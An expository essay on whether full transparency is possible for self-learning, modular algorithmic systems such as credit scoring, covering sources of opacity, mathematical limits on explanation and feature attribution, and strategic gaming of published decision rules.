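# Limits of full transparency for self-learning and modular algorithmic systems

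## What full transparency would require

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people outside an organisation should be able to find out how its automated systems reach their results. Demand for it dates back to the 1970s, when lenders adopted automated credit scores, and has grown as organisations have automated more decisions. Software now approves loans, picks tax returns for audit, selects air travellers for searches and orders the posts on social networks. The people affected usually see the outcome but little of what led to it.

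Full transparency means disclosing everything that determines a system's outputs (code, data, learned parameters and settings) and providing an explanation people can understand. A system is opaque to any audience that does not know how it works, whatever the reason.

There are two arguments that full transparency is too much to require. The first is that nobody can completely explain a system that keeps learning and divides its work among many components. The second is that people who know a system's rules will manipulate it until it no longer does its job. Both seem plausible at first, but they also benefit the companies and agencies that would have to disclose the information, which is a good reason to examine them closely.

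### A lender's credit score

A lender that decides on loans by computer wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but it cannot observe this on the day of the application. So it relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as payment history and income. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, points out that credit and insurance scoring exists to estimate something nobody can measure directly.

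The lender turns its proxies into a score with a model, a formula containing numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. A simple model multiplies each fact about the applicant by a parameter and adds up the results. A model may have anywhere from a dozen parameters to billions. To find them, the lender gives a training program its records of past loans, including which borrowers defaulted. The program starts with poor parameters, predicts the outcomes of the old loans, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The lender holds back some of the records, perhaps a fifth, to check that the model can predict loans it was not trained on. The philosopher de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, compares this process to engineering because it finds a workable solution, with no guarantee that it is the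 best one.

Borrowers and the economy change, so the lender retrains the model every month by running the same program on records that include the latest repayments and defaults. This changes the model's parameters but not its code, so the model might refuse an applicant on 31 March and accept them on 1 April with the same income and debts. Some systems update after every decision, which engineers call online learning. Both kinds of system are self-learning, because their behaviour is learned from data and changes with new data.

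The lender also uses a fraud filter bought from an outside vendor, which processes each application before the credit model does and returns a number for how suspicious it looks. The credit model takes that number as an input, along with income and payment history, and a fixed rule then compares the final score with a cut-off. A chain in which one component's output becomes the next one's input is called a pipeline, and a system built this way is modular. The lender sees the fraud number but not how it is calculated, and the vendor may retrain the filter on its own schedule. If the new version gives higher numbers to people who have recently moved house, their credit scores may fall even though the lender has changed nothing.

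### What people ask for, and who is asking

Someone who asks this lender for transparency could want to see the parts of its system, an explanation of how the whole system works, or the reason for one decision.

Full transparency would require publishing the training program, the loan records, the current parameters, the cut-off and whatever the vendor will disclose. This is laborious but conceptually simple, and it may explain very little. As Kroll and colleagues note, the code alone shows the learning method but not the rule derived from the data. Someone who also has the parameters can calculate any applicant's score exactly but may still be unable to explain in words what raises a score.

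An account of the whole system would describe which kinds of applicant do well, how the fraud number and the payment history interact, and where the system tends to go wrong. A reason for one decision covers much less. American credit bureaus already have to supply something like it under a 2003 statute, which de Laat cites, that entitles consumers to a list of the key factors that hurt their score. Four lines in a letter may be all that a refused applicant needs, but they can't show whether the model treats women worse than men, because that is a pattern across thousands of decisions.

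The demand for transparency can also be divided by the stages of an organisation's work. The law professor Zarsky (2013), in *Transparent Predictions*, studied how governments predict tax evasion and other unlawful acts. The philosopher Danaher (2014), in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, summarises Zarsky's scheme as three stages in which an agency collects data, analyses them, and uses the resulting predictions. Each stage has its own disclosures. For the stage of use, for example, an agency could publish how accurate its predictions were and how many innocent people they flagged, without revealing any code. De Laat thinks it futile to match reasons for transparency to single stages, since a bias in the data passes into the model and then into the decisions. That seems right for someone looking for bias, but it is less convincing for an applicant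 who only wants to know why they were rejected.

The audience matters as much as the content. The person being judged wants a reason and a chance to contest it. A regulator wants to test whether the lender obeys the law, and can hire experts and keep what they learn confidential. A researcher looks for patterns across many cases and needs data in bulk. The public has to decide whether it wants lenders to work this way at all. Publication serves all these audiences, but it also helps fraudsters. It also relies on somebody competent reading what the lender publishes. *Transparent to whom* (2018) mainly argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

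### Three sources of opacity

The standard explanation of why a system like the lender's might be opaque comes from Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society. Her paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity.

- Secrecy. The lender or its vendor chooses to keep the workings to itself, to protect a product or to stay ahead of people who would abuse it.
- Lack of technical literacy. The lender could publish everything, and most applicants still could not read code.
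- The scale of machine learning. Even a specialist with full access may be unable to say why the model does what it does, because a procedure that adjusts huge numbers of parameters to reduce an error has no reason to produce steps that match human reasoning.

Burrell illustrated the problem of scale with a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. A person would describe an 8 as two loops, but the network does not break the task into loops and strokes, and its parameters do not correspond to them.

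A decision tree, by contrast, is a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that anyone can follow from top to bottom. De Laat describes how the search for accuracy removes this clarity. The lender trains hundreds of trees, each on a different random sample of its records, and combines their votes. Each tree is still readable, but the decision comes from the vote, and no single tree contains the reason for it.

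The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. A court can order a secretive lender to open its files, and an applicant who cannot read code can ask someone who can. Neither measure reduces the opacity that comes from scale. In practice the sources also mask one another. An applicant who is told that the system is "too complex to explain" cannot tell whether the obstacle is the mathematics or a clause in the vendor's contract.

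### The two arguments, step by step

The argument from complexity runs as follows.

1. Full transparency requires an explanation, in terms people can understand, of everything that determines a system's outputs.
2. In a self-learning, modular system those determinants are too numerous for a person to follow, they keep changing, and they lie with several teams or firms.
3. So nobody can give such an explanation, however willing the operator may be.

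The second premise combines claims about change, scale and divided work, which differ in strength. On change, Kroll and colleagues write that with online learning "any disclosure will be obsolete as soon as it is made", and that even the code and the data are not enough to reproduce the system's behaviour without a record of exactly when and how it interacted with its surroundings. That is a serious obstacle for a system that updates after every query, but the lender retrains only once a month. A description published in early April stays accurate for weeks, at least until the fraud vendor changes something, and the lender can keep the March parameters for anyone who disputes a March refusal. Kroll and colleagues themselves offer a tool for making such records verifiable, the cryptographic commitment. It works like a sealed envelope, in that the lender fixes a version of its model in advance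 and anyone can later check that the lender did not swap it for another. Monthly retraining therefore means that the lender has to keep updating its explanation, not that explanation is impossible. Any case for impossibility has to rest on the claim about scale or the claim about divided work.

A different kind of argument concerns gaming, which means changing a feature that a system measures in order to get a better result, without improving what that feature is meant to indicate.

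1. The system judges people by proxies.
2. People who know the proxies can alter them without altering what the proxies stand for.
3. If enough people do this, the proxies stop predicting and the system stops doing its job.
4. The job is worth doing.
5. So the operator should keep at least part of the rule from the people it judges.

Kroll and colleagues give the example of the American tax authority, which looks for signs in a tax return that correlate with evasion. Evaders who know these signs can remove them from their returns and keep evading tax. Similarly, an applicant to the lender might pay off a card with borrowed money the week before applying, and so appear less risky than they are.

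The fourth premise is easy to overlook, and Danaher draws attention to it in a later post for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. Reconstructing Zarsky's argument, he points out that someone who thinks a government's aim is illegitimate has no reason to mind if disclosure defeats it. The second premise holds only under certain conditions, above all that the proxy is easy to change and loosely tied to its target.

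De Laat's example of a system without proxies is a site that ranks hotels by adding up guests' ratings, which are themselves what the ranking is meant to show. Hoteliers who learn that cleanliness counts will clean their rooms, which benefits everyone. De Laat admits that some will also buy fake reviews, but they could do that without seeing the formula. Card use, by contrast, only predicts repayment, and an applicant can change it while remaining just as likely to default.

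The two arguments are in tension. If a system is so complex that experts with full access cannot understand it, a tax cheat with the same access should struggle to exploit it. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that complexity does tend to hinder gaming. Both arguments can still be true, because explaining a system completely requires knowledge of all of it, whereas a cheat may need only one useful fact, such as that large charitable donations attract an audit. But an operator who relies on both should specify which parts of the system are too obscure to explain and which are clear enough to abuse.

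### Where the arguments came from

Both concerns appear in Zarsky's 2013 article. Among the main reasons to limit disclosure, he included the risk that it would thwart government policy and the risk that published predictions would create new stereotypes. He treated complexity as something to fix. In another IEET post, Danaher reports that Zarsky wanted agencies to use analytical methods that the people affected could understand. Danaher doubted that this was realistic, given the pressure to use more accurate models that are harder to follow.

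*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2016) is mainly about whether seeing inside a system amounts to understanding it. Its list of ten limits of transparency mentions gaming only in passing, as something companies invoke when they resist transparency. Ananny and Crawford argue that code, training data and test data together give only a snapshot of something that keeps changing, and that when a system is distributed across its surroundings, there is no "single" system to look into. The second point is the clearest early statement of the complexity argument as it applies to modular systems. They conclude that overseers should look across the whole arrangement of people and machines, and should ask whether anyone ought to build a system that even its makers cannot account for.

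In 2017, Kroll and colleagues presented the two arguments together as reasons why publishing source code cannot by itself make decisions accountable. Later that year, de Laat gave the fullest list of objections. His list includes gaming, inherent opacity, privacy, since published training data would expose the people in it, and trade secrecy, since companies fear losing their advantage to competitors. He noted that privacy, gaming and trade secrecy concern harm that disclosure might do, while inherent opacity means only that disclosure might do little good. This last claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that transparency is impossible.

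De Laat recommended full transparency only for oversight bodies, with an explanation for each person affected by a decision. But he argued that the objection from inherent opacity would disappear if organisations chose models that people can read, though these might be less accurate. Kroll and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that using an uninterpretable system instead of an interpretable one is a design decision. On this view, the lender cannot simply say that its hundreds of voting trees are beyond explanation, because it could have used one tree.

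In their 2019 article, Cofone and Strandburg observed that governments and companies often cite gaming to justify secrecy about things they could feasibly disclose, and that something can be disclosed about even the most opaque model. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), they add that decision-makers who put their own benefit ahead of society's can use worries about gaming and trade secrets as cover.

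## Philosophical and mathematical arguments about complete explanation

Anyone who claims that nobody can completely explain a self-learning, modular system should specify what a complete explanation would contain. A person who can calculate every score from the parameters of a lender's scoring model may still be unable to explain any of the scores, so the parameters alone would not be enough.

### Algorithm, code and run

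In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training, and considers only the opacity that experts face even with full access. Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that these experts might lack.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
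- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

People can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, understood their algorithm but not what the code was doing. They knew which mathematical function they wanted to compute, but when they computed it with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in their field had noticed.

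The reverse is usually true of neural networks. An engineer with the parameters of a small network can trace how every unit responds to an image and predict the classification, so they know how the code produces its result. They may still be unable to state the rule the network has learned.

Explaining a system's output can require examining the individual run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and a physicist who understood both the algorithm and the code would not find the damage by reading either. Conversely, a perfect record of what went into a lender's model and what came out for one applicant would not be enough to work out how the model treats applicants in general.

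Creel adds that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. An engineer who says "we know how it works" and a critic who says "nobody knows how it works" may both be right, because the engineer may mean the first algorithm and the critic the second.

To understand a program, a person needs a map of its parts and how they interact. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that checking a long program this way could take more than a lifetime, and that the person might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Following one path through the program is not enough either, since the easiest path to follow may be the one that ends immediately in an error message.

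Creel concludes that removing opacity completely requires all three kinds of transparency, but that one kind can be enough for a particular purpose. For example, a refused applicant who suspects that a clerk mistyped their income needs only transparency about the run.

### Looking inside and understanding

Ananny and Crawford are more sceptical. Most of the ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing* concern matters such as power, trust and professional secrecy, but four concern complexity and change.

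Ananny and Crawford describe a gap between seeing a system and understanding it. They draw on pragmatist philosophers such as William James, who held that ideas become true by helping people deal with the rest of their experience. On this view, people learn what a system is by watching how it affects its surroundings as well as by examining its parts. That is a good reason to experiment with the lender's model as well as read it, but an experiment is also a way of explaining something.

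Disclosure can also make important information harder to find. An organisation that has to share its records may print them all out, leaving investigators to search hundreds of reams of paper for the incriminating page. Some organisations do this on purpose, but the volume of records can have the same effect by accident. The lender could easily cause this problem by publishing ten million loan records without an index. However, an auditor with time and a computer can overcome it, and the lender could have supplied a summary.

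An organisation can account for itself periodically, after the event, or open itself to continuous inspection. Periodic accounts miss whatever changed between them, though saved copies of each month's model largely solve this problem for the lender.

The remaining limit is technical, in that even the people who build a system may not understand it. It is the only one of the four that could support the claim that nobody *can* explain such systems. But it describes what engineers understood in 2016, and researchers have since made measurable progress in explaining neural networks. Showing that an explanation is impossible takes a proof, and several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to supply one.

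### Explanations shorter than the model

The most general attempt is Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Rao treats a model as a function that assigns an output to every possible input, and an explanation as another such function simple enough for people to grasp. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function.

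His central theorem is that any explanation simpler than the model by more than a small constant must give a different output on at least one input. To prove this, suppose the simpler explanation agreed with the model on every input. Then the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose the lender asks 20 yes-or-no questions, which gives 1,048,576 possible applicants. Its model accepts everyone with a clean payment history and refuses everyone else, except that it does the opposite for 1,000 possible applicants scattered without any pattern. An exact description has to identify those exceptions, which takes about 11,500 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. The sentence "it accepts people with a clean payment history" is far shorter, so by the theorem it must be wrong for some possible applicants,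 but it is right for 99.9% of them.

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one case. That case could be an applicant who will never exist, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of mortgage payments. Rao also proves the converse, that if a model is simple enough for people to grasp, a perfect explanation exists, because the model can serve as its own explanation. The theorem therefore does not apply to a lender that uses a short scorecard.

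A model with a billion parameters is not necessarily complex in Rao's sense, because the parameters may contain much repetition. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general, so nobody can measure the complexity of the lender's model to show that it is beyond human comprehension.

Rao also argues that regulators face a trilemma, in which they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. This claim is less secure than the theorem behind it. The proof requires the error to become substantial as models grow more complex, but the bound it uses is only the smallest possible change to a single output, which doesn't grow with complexity. For a credit score with several decimal places, that change could be minute. The trilemma therefore holds if regulators tolerate no wrong answers, but it is unproved if they would accept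 a small average error. Rao's practical advice doesn't depend on the trilemma. He recommends that regulators state how much error an explanation may contain, with stricter limits for riskier uses, and he points out that a rule requiring "full explainability" with no stated tolerance is impossible to meet when the model is complex.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation that matched its model perfectly would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. She recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A short list of if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

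Rudin's reply, like de Laat's similar objection, is strong against this lender, whose data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts. Her argument is much weaker for tasks such as translation or conversation, where nobody has written a short list of rules that performs well.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, study systems that produce responses with certain probabilities instead of one fixed output, including language models. They prove that a system cannot perform a complex task well and also have an explanation that is both interpretable to people and completely faithful to the system. Interpretability is hard to define, so they use a necessary condition for it, that the explanation be short. A long, repetitive text could also be easy to follow, but it would have a short equivalent.

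Their result is an inequality. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct responses

All three quantities are in bits. Surprise measures performance, and a better system has less of it. A system that gave the correct response a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The complexity of a response is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question.

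The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets its reader calculate the probability of every response. The reader can then use those probabilities to identify the correct response from a code about as long as the system's surprise. Together, the explanation and the code describe the response, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. If a correct response takes 10,000 bits to specify and the system's surprise is 2,000 bits, a faithful explanation needs at least roughly 8,000 bits.

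That is about 1,100 characters of plain text, which most people could read in a minute. The inequality is rather weak for single responses. Anyone can specify a response by writing it out in full, so its complexity can hardly exceed its length, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the response. For a loan decision, which is one bit (yes or no), it requires nothing. It requires more when one explanation has to cover many responses, because together they can be treated as one long response.

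The inequality also applies only if the task is complex, and Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing a task's complexity in practice. They hypothesise that no short program can write good text, citing as evidence that text generation did not work well until large language models arrived. They conclude that regulators should expect every explanation to be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

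### Scores for individual features

Companies rarely try to explain a whole model. They more often use feature attribution, which gives each fact about a case a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy two common axioms.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output over some comparison group, called the baseline.
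- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, satisfy both axioms. Even for a model with one feature, a positive attribution from such a method does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often infer that it does.

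If a lender's model uses only income, completeness fixes the attribution for income as the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 60 when the average is 60 therefore gets an attribution of zero. A small pay rise could still raise their score sharply, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the model behaves near their current income. The attribution is zero in all three cases because it compares the applicant's score with the average, whereas the applicant wants to know the effect of a small change in income.

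Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near one applicant, such as whether the score rises or falls with income. However they interpret the attribution, their rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers cannot add up to more than 1 across all the models they might face, which is no better than a coin flip. The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies away from the applicant, and that the models are flexible enough to follow any local pattern and then continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and attributions give the right answer for them.

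A result about all the models someone might face could still be irrelevant to the models that training produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. They then used attributions to judge, for sampled cases, whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but did about as badly on images.

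These failures are serious, since a lender might well send such numbers to refused applicants. But they are failures of particular methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues also describe one that works, which is to run the model many times with slightly altered inputs and observe how its output changes. For ten features, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is quick for a small model, although the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For an auditor, permission to query the model may be more useful than any attribution the lender publishes.

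*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines a further problem, which retraining creates when correlated features are ranked by importance. Suppose applicants' incomes and rents rise and fall together. The lender's March model might rely mainly on income and its April model mainly on rent, while both predict repayment equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect.

Suppose a ranking must be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it always puts one feature above the other. To be complete, it must put either income or rent first. To be stable, it must keep the same order in March and April, which makes it unfaithful to one of the two models. A computer has checked the four-line proof in Lean, a language for verifying proofs.

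Averaging the attributions over many retrained models partly solves the problem. The variance of the result falls in proportion to the number of models, but correlated features end up with similar scores, so the ranking no longer shows which of them matters more. For the lender, that tradeoff seems reasonable. "Your income and rent together counted against you" is true in both months, and an applicant gains little from learning which of the two features the latest model happened to weight more heavily.

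### Quick questions and slow ones

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can take too long. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, using the example of a journal that accepts or rejects papers by computer and has to justify a rejection. The editor might tell the author the smallest set of changes that would have led to acceptance. Or the editor might give a sufficient reason, such as that the journal rejects every paper with more than ten pages and small type. The editor might also report what share of papers with a given feature the journal accepts.

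For each of these questions, Barceló and colleagues worked out how computing time grows with the size of the model, assuming every feature is a yes-or-no fact. In the table, "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
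| What is the smallest sufficient reason for the decision? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases with these features does the model accept? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can find the answer quickly in every case. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

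A lender using a linear scorecard can find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal by adding the largest missing items first. The lender doesn't need to search through combinations, because each item adds the same points whatever the others are. Suppose the scorecard gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for clean payments, 2 for owning a home and 1 for not having moved recently, and the cut-off is 8. An applicant with only the last two scores 3 and is refused. A steady job would bring the score to 7, which is not enough, and clean payments would bring it to 10, so the minimum is two changes.

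In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Two changes that are useless separately may work together, so the lender may have to try combinations. With 60 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion billion combinations.

Some questions in the table are hard to answer even for models simpler than neural networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for a decision tree, and counting accepted cases exactly is hard for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for linear models but, on standard assumptions, not for neural networks. They say that their measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability and that a comparison between models depends on the questions chosen.

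Later work has extended the pattern. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) covers statements such as "even if you had earned more, we would still have refused you". These are again quick to compute for linear models and decision trees but NP-complete for neural networks. In the original questions, the smallest change may be absurd, such as becoming ten years younger, so *Hard to Explain* (2024) uses a second model to restrict the answers to realistic cases. If that second model is a neural network, it largely determines how hard the explanations are to compute, even when the model making the decisions is simple. A lender with a readable scorecard could thus make its explanations hard to compute by adding a complicated component beside it.

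All of these are worst-case results. They show that no method is quick for every neural network, but not whether the lender's network is one of the difficult ones. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work, and suggest looking for features that better predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

The worst case also matters less when the answer is short. If the lender wants to tell an applicant about at most four changes out of 60 possible ones, there are about 524,000 combinations to try, which takes a modest amount of computing for a small network. If none of them works, the lender can usefully tell the applicant that no four changes would have been enough. If the search succeeds, the result is a sentence the applicant can read, however long the search took.

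### Explaining what a system is for

The theorems all concern the relation between a model's inputs and its outputs. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that this is too narrow a view of explanation. The people who built a system can explain what they wanted it to do, why they chose its design, data and method over others, and what tests convinced them that it was good enough to use. Outsiders can also study its inputs, its outputs and the consequences of using it. In Kroll's view, no system is wholly inscrutable, and those who say otherwise shift attention from the people responsible to the machinery.

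Kroll gives an example from lending. A model could learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, because good clothes correlate with income. But wearing good clothes doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and a lender that examined the model critically would reject it. To do so, the lender would need to know that the model relies on clothing and ask whether it should, but would not need to interpret every parameter.

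He also points to aviation, where engineers begin by stating properties that must always hold. For example, to ensure that the pilot's control always moves the corresponding wing surface, they may fit several actuators in case one fails. The lender could similarly require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score when everything else stays the same. It could choose a type of model that guarantees this and publish the guarantee. Applicants would then know how the model treats income in this respect, even though nobody could describe the model completely.

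This does not fully refute the argument from complexity, because a statement of purpose and test results falls well short of full transparency. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned models are generally difficult to understand, but he argues that people can govern a system without that understanding, much as they rely on complex aircraft. He calls deploying inadequate technology "malpractice". If he is right about governance, an operator that proves its model is too complex to explain completely must still explain why it uses the model.

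Operators may set themselves easy tests. Kroll observes that advertising companies can hardly explain their systems' individual choices but maintain the systems because they are profitable and attract clicks. Profit is a reasonable test of whether a system serves the company, but not of whether it treats people fairly. This is presumably why Kroll wants operators to publish their assumptions and their reasons for thinking a system adequate, so that others can object to the test as well as the result.

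Kroll is less interested in explanations for individuals, which he thinks reveal little about discrimination between groups and do little to correct the imbalance of power between a person and an institution. He is right, but an applicant refused credit may only want to know, for example, whether to pay off a card before applying again. The lender can often answer that by running its model a few thousand times, and Kroll's argument doesn't justify withholding the answer.

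### The standard for people

Human decision-makers, such as loan officers, could not give a complete explanation either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of algorithms often apply a double standard. People don't ask a judge or a doctor to describe the activity of their neurons. They accept reasons stated as beliefs and aims, even though psychologists have found that people often reconstruct their reasons after the fact. Zerilli and colleagues think comparable reasons should be enough from a machine.

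Their argument works well against anyone who rejects a system only because its explanation is incomplete, since every human official would fail the same test. It is weaker as a case for requiring the same degree of explanation from officials and models. One loan officer's quirks affect the people who come to that officer's desk, while one model's may affect every applicant in the country. A model is also much easier to examine. An auditor can submit the same application 20,000 times with small variations, and neither fatigue nor memory of previous answers will affect the results. It is fair to expect a better explanation where one is available with little effort.

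The philosopher Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may limit themselves to reasons the public can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, an experienced loan officer might notice something odd about an application but approve the loan because the form looks fine and they can't put their suspicion into words.

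Publishing an explanation of a finished model does not change the model's decisions, but it may make the lender more cautious. A lender that has to justify every refusal in plain language may switch to a model whose decisions are easy to explain. By Rudin's account, this would often reduce accuracy little or not at all. Where the readable model does predict worse, some applicants will get loans they cannot repay and others will be refused loans they could have repaid, even though the lender can clearly explain each decision.

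## Theoretical models of gaming a known rule

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their goal. For example, pupils with many books at home tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could use the number of books to predict success. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) observe in *Strategic Classification* that parents who learned of this rule could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

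Whether publishing a rule makes it less useful depends on the rule and on the people it applies to. Taken literally, the law would make every published criterion useless, but a swimming school can announce that its advanced class is for people who can swim 50 metres, and the test works as well as before because the only way to pass is to swim. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have tried to work out how the effect of publication varies with the rule and the people.

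### Four conditions for harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure cannot seriously increase harmful gaming unless four conditions all hold.

1. The proxy is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing them is worth the cost, both for each feature and for all the necessary changes together.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving.

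A loan applicant who pays off a card with borrowed money meets all four conditions, but many other cases fail at least one. A job applicant who is 5 feet 1 inch tall cannot change her height when she learns that an employer prefers tall shelf-stackers, though she can point out that short workers are better at filling the lower shelves. A drug smuggler who learns that last-minute tickets bought with cash attract attention could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but this may hamper the trade if it depends on speed and on leaving no records. A borrower who starts paying bills on time because it counts towards a credit score has probably become a better borrower.

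Cofone and Strandburg also separate what a system predicts from how it predicts it. A parole system might predict rearrest as a stand-in for violent crime. Knowing this does not tell prisoners how to lower their predicted risk, but it lets the public object that rearrest is a poor stand-in. An operator can therefore almost always disclose what its system predicts. Cofone and Strandburg think it can often list the features too, as long as it withholds how they combine. This seems too optimistic where the direction of a feature's effect is obvious. An applicant who knows that card debt counts will try to hide it, even without knowing its exact weight.

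According to Cofone and Strandburg, the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky named four strategies that people being judged might use in *The Algorithm Game* (2018). In avoidance, a drunk driver takes a route without a checkpoint. In altered conduct, a smuggler books travel early to avoid fitting a profile. In altered input, a job applicant invents a degree. In obfuscation, a smuggling ring sends many innocent travellers who fit the profile to waste inspectors' time.

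Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure makes few of these forms of gaming much easier. Applicants can lie on a form without knowing the formula, and an employer can check their claims with the university. Obfuscation takes considerable resources and makes little sense outside law enforcement. The remaining strategy is altered conduct, which they consider to include avoidance as a special case. A decision-maker can respond to altered conduct by finding a better proxy. For example, a software company that screens applicants by their magazine subscriptions could switch to their grades in software engineering. It would then benefit from publishing the criterion, because applicants would study harder.

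The four conditions are a useful filter, but researchers use mathematical models to predict how many people will respond to a published rule and to work out what the operator should do about it.

### A game between a lender and its applicants

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects can change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better decision. In the version by Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker first commits to a published rule, then each person sees the rule and decides whether to change their features. Economists call games with this order of moves Stackelberg games.

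A person with features x changes them to the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is +1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it refuses, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. Acceptance is therefore worth two units more than refusal, so nobody will make a change that costs more than two. The decision-maker knows these costs and wants to classify people correctly by their *original* features. The changes never make anyone more deserving, so the fourth condition for harmful gaming always holds.

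Suppose a lender's applicants have a quality q, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with q of at least 0.5 deserve a loan. An applicant who does nothing gets a score equal to q. Any applicant can inflate their score at a cost that rises steadily with the size of the increase, and an increase of 0.2 costs as much as the loan is worth. The table shows the results of four policies.

| Lender's cut-off | What applicants do | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused | Pay to inflate |
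|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, secret | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5, published | Aim for 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7, published | Aim for 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7, secret | Aim for 0.6, their best guess | 0% | 20% | 20% |

If the lender publishes a cut-off of 0.5, undeserving applicants with q between 0.3 and 0.5 inflate their scores and get loans. If it publishes 0.7, an applicant with q of 0.45 can reach only 0.65 and gives up, while everyone who deserves a loan can reach 0.7. The lender then makes no errors, even though every applicant knows the rule and many inflate their scores. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a very similar example, in which a decision-maker raises a published cut-off from 50 to 52 and remains perfectly accurate.

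A secret cut-off of 0.5 that nobody responds to is just as accurate for the lender and better for applicants. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, a follow-up to their 2019 article, Cofone and Strandburg point out that gaming harms society in two ways, because people waste effort and the proxy becomes less informative. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 prevents only the loss of information. The people wasting effort are now deserving applicants with q between 0.5 and 0.7, who have to inflate their scores to get loans they would have got without trying if everyone had been honest.

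The example also depends on all applicants being equally able to inflate their scores. Suppose instead that half of them, spread evenly across all levels of quality, can't inflate. A published cut-off of 0.5 then wrongly accepts 10% of all applicants, all inflaters, while a cut-off of 0.7 wrongly refuses 10%, all of whom deserved a loan but couldn't inflate. Any cut-off in between produces some of each error, and the total is still 10%. A cut-off that stays secret is therefore more accurate than any published one, and a lender that publishes has to choose who bears the errors.

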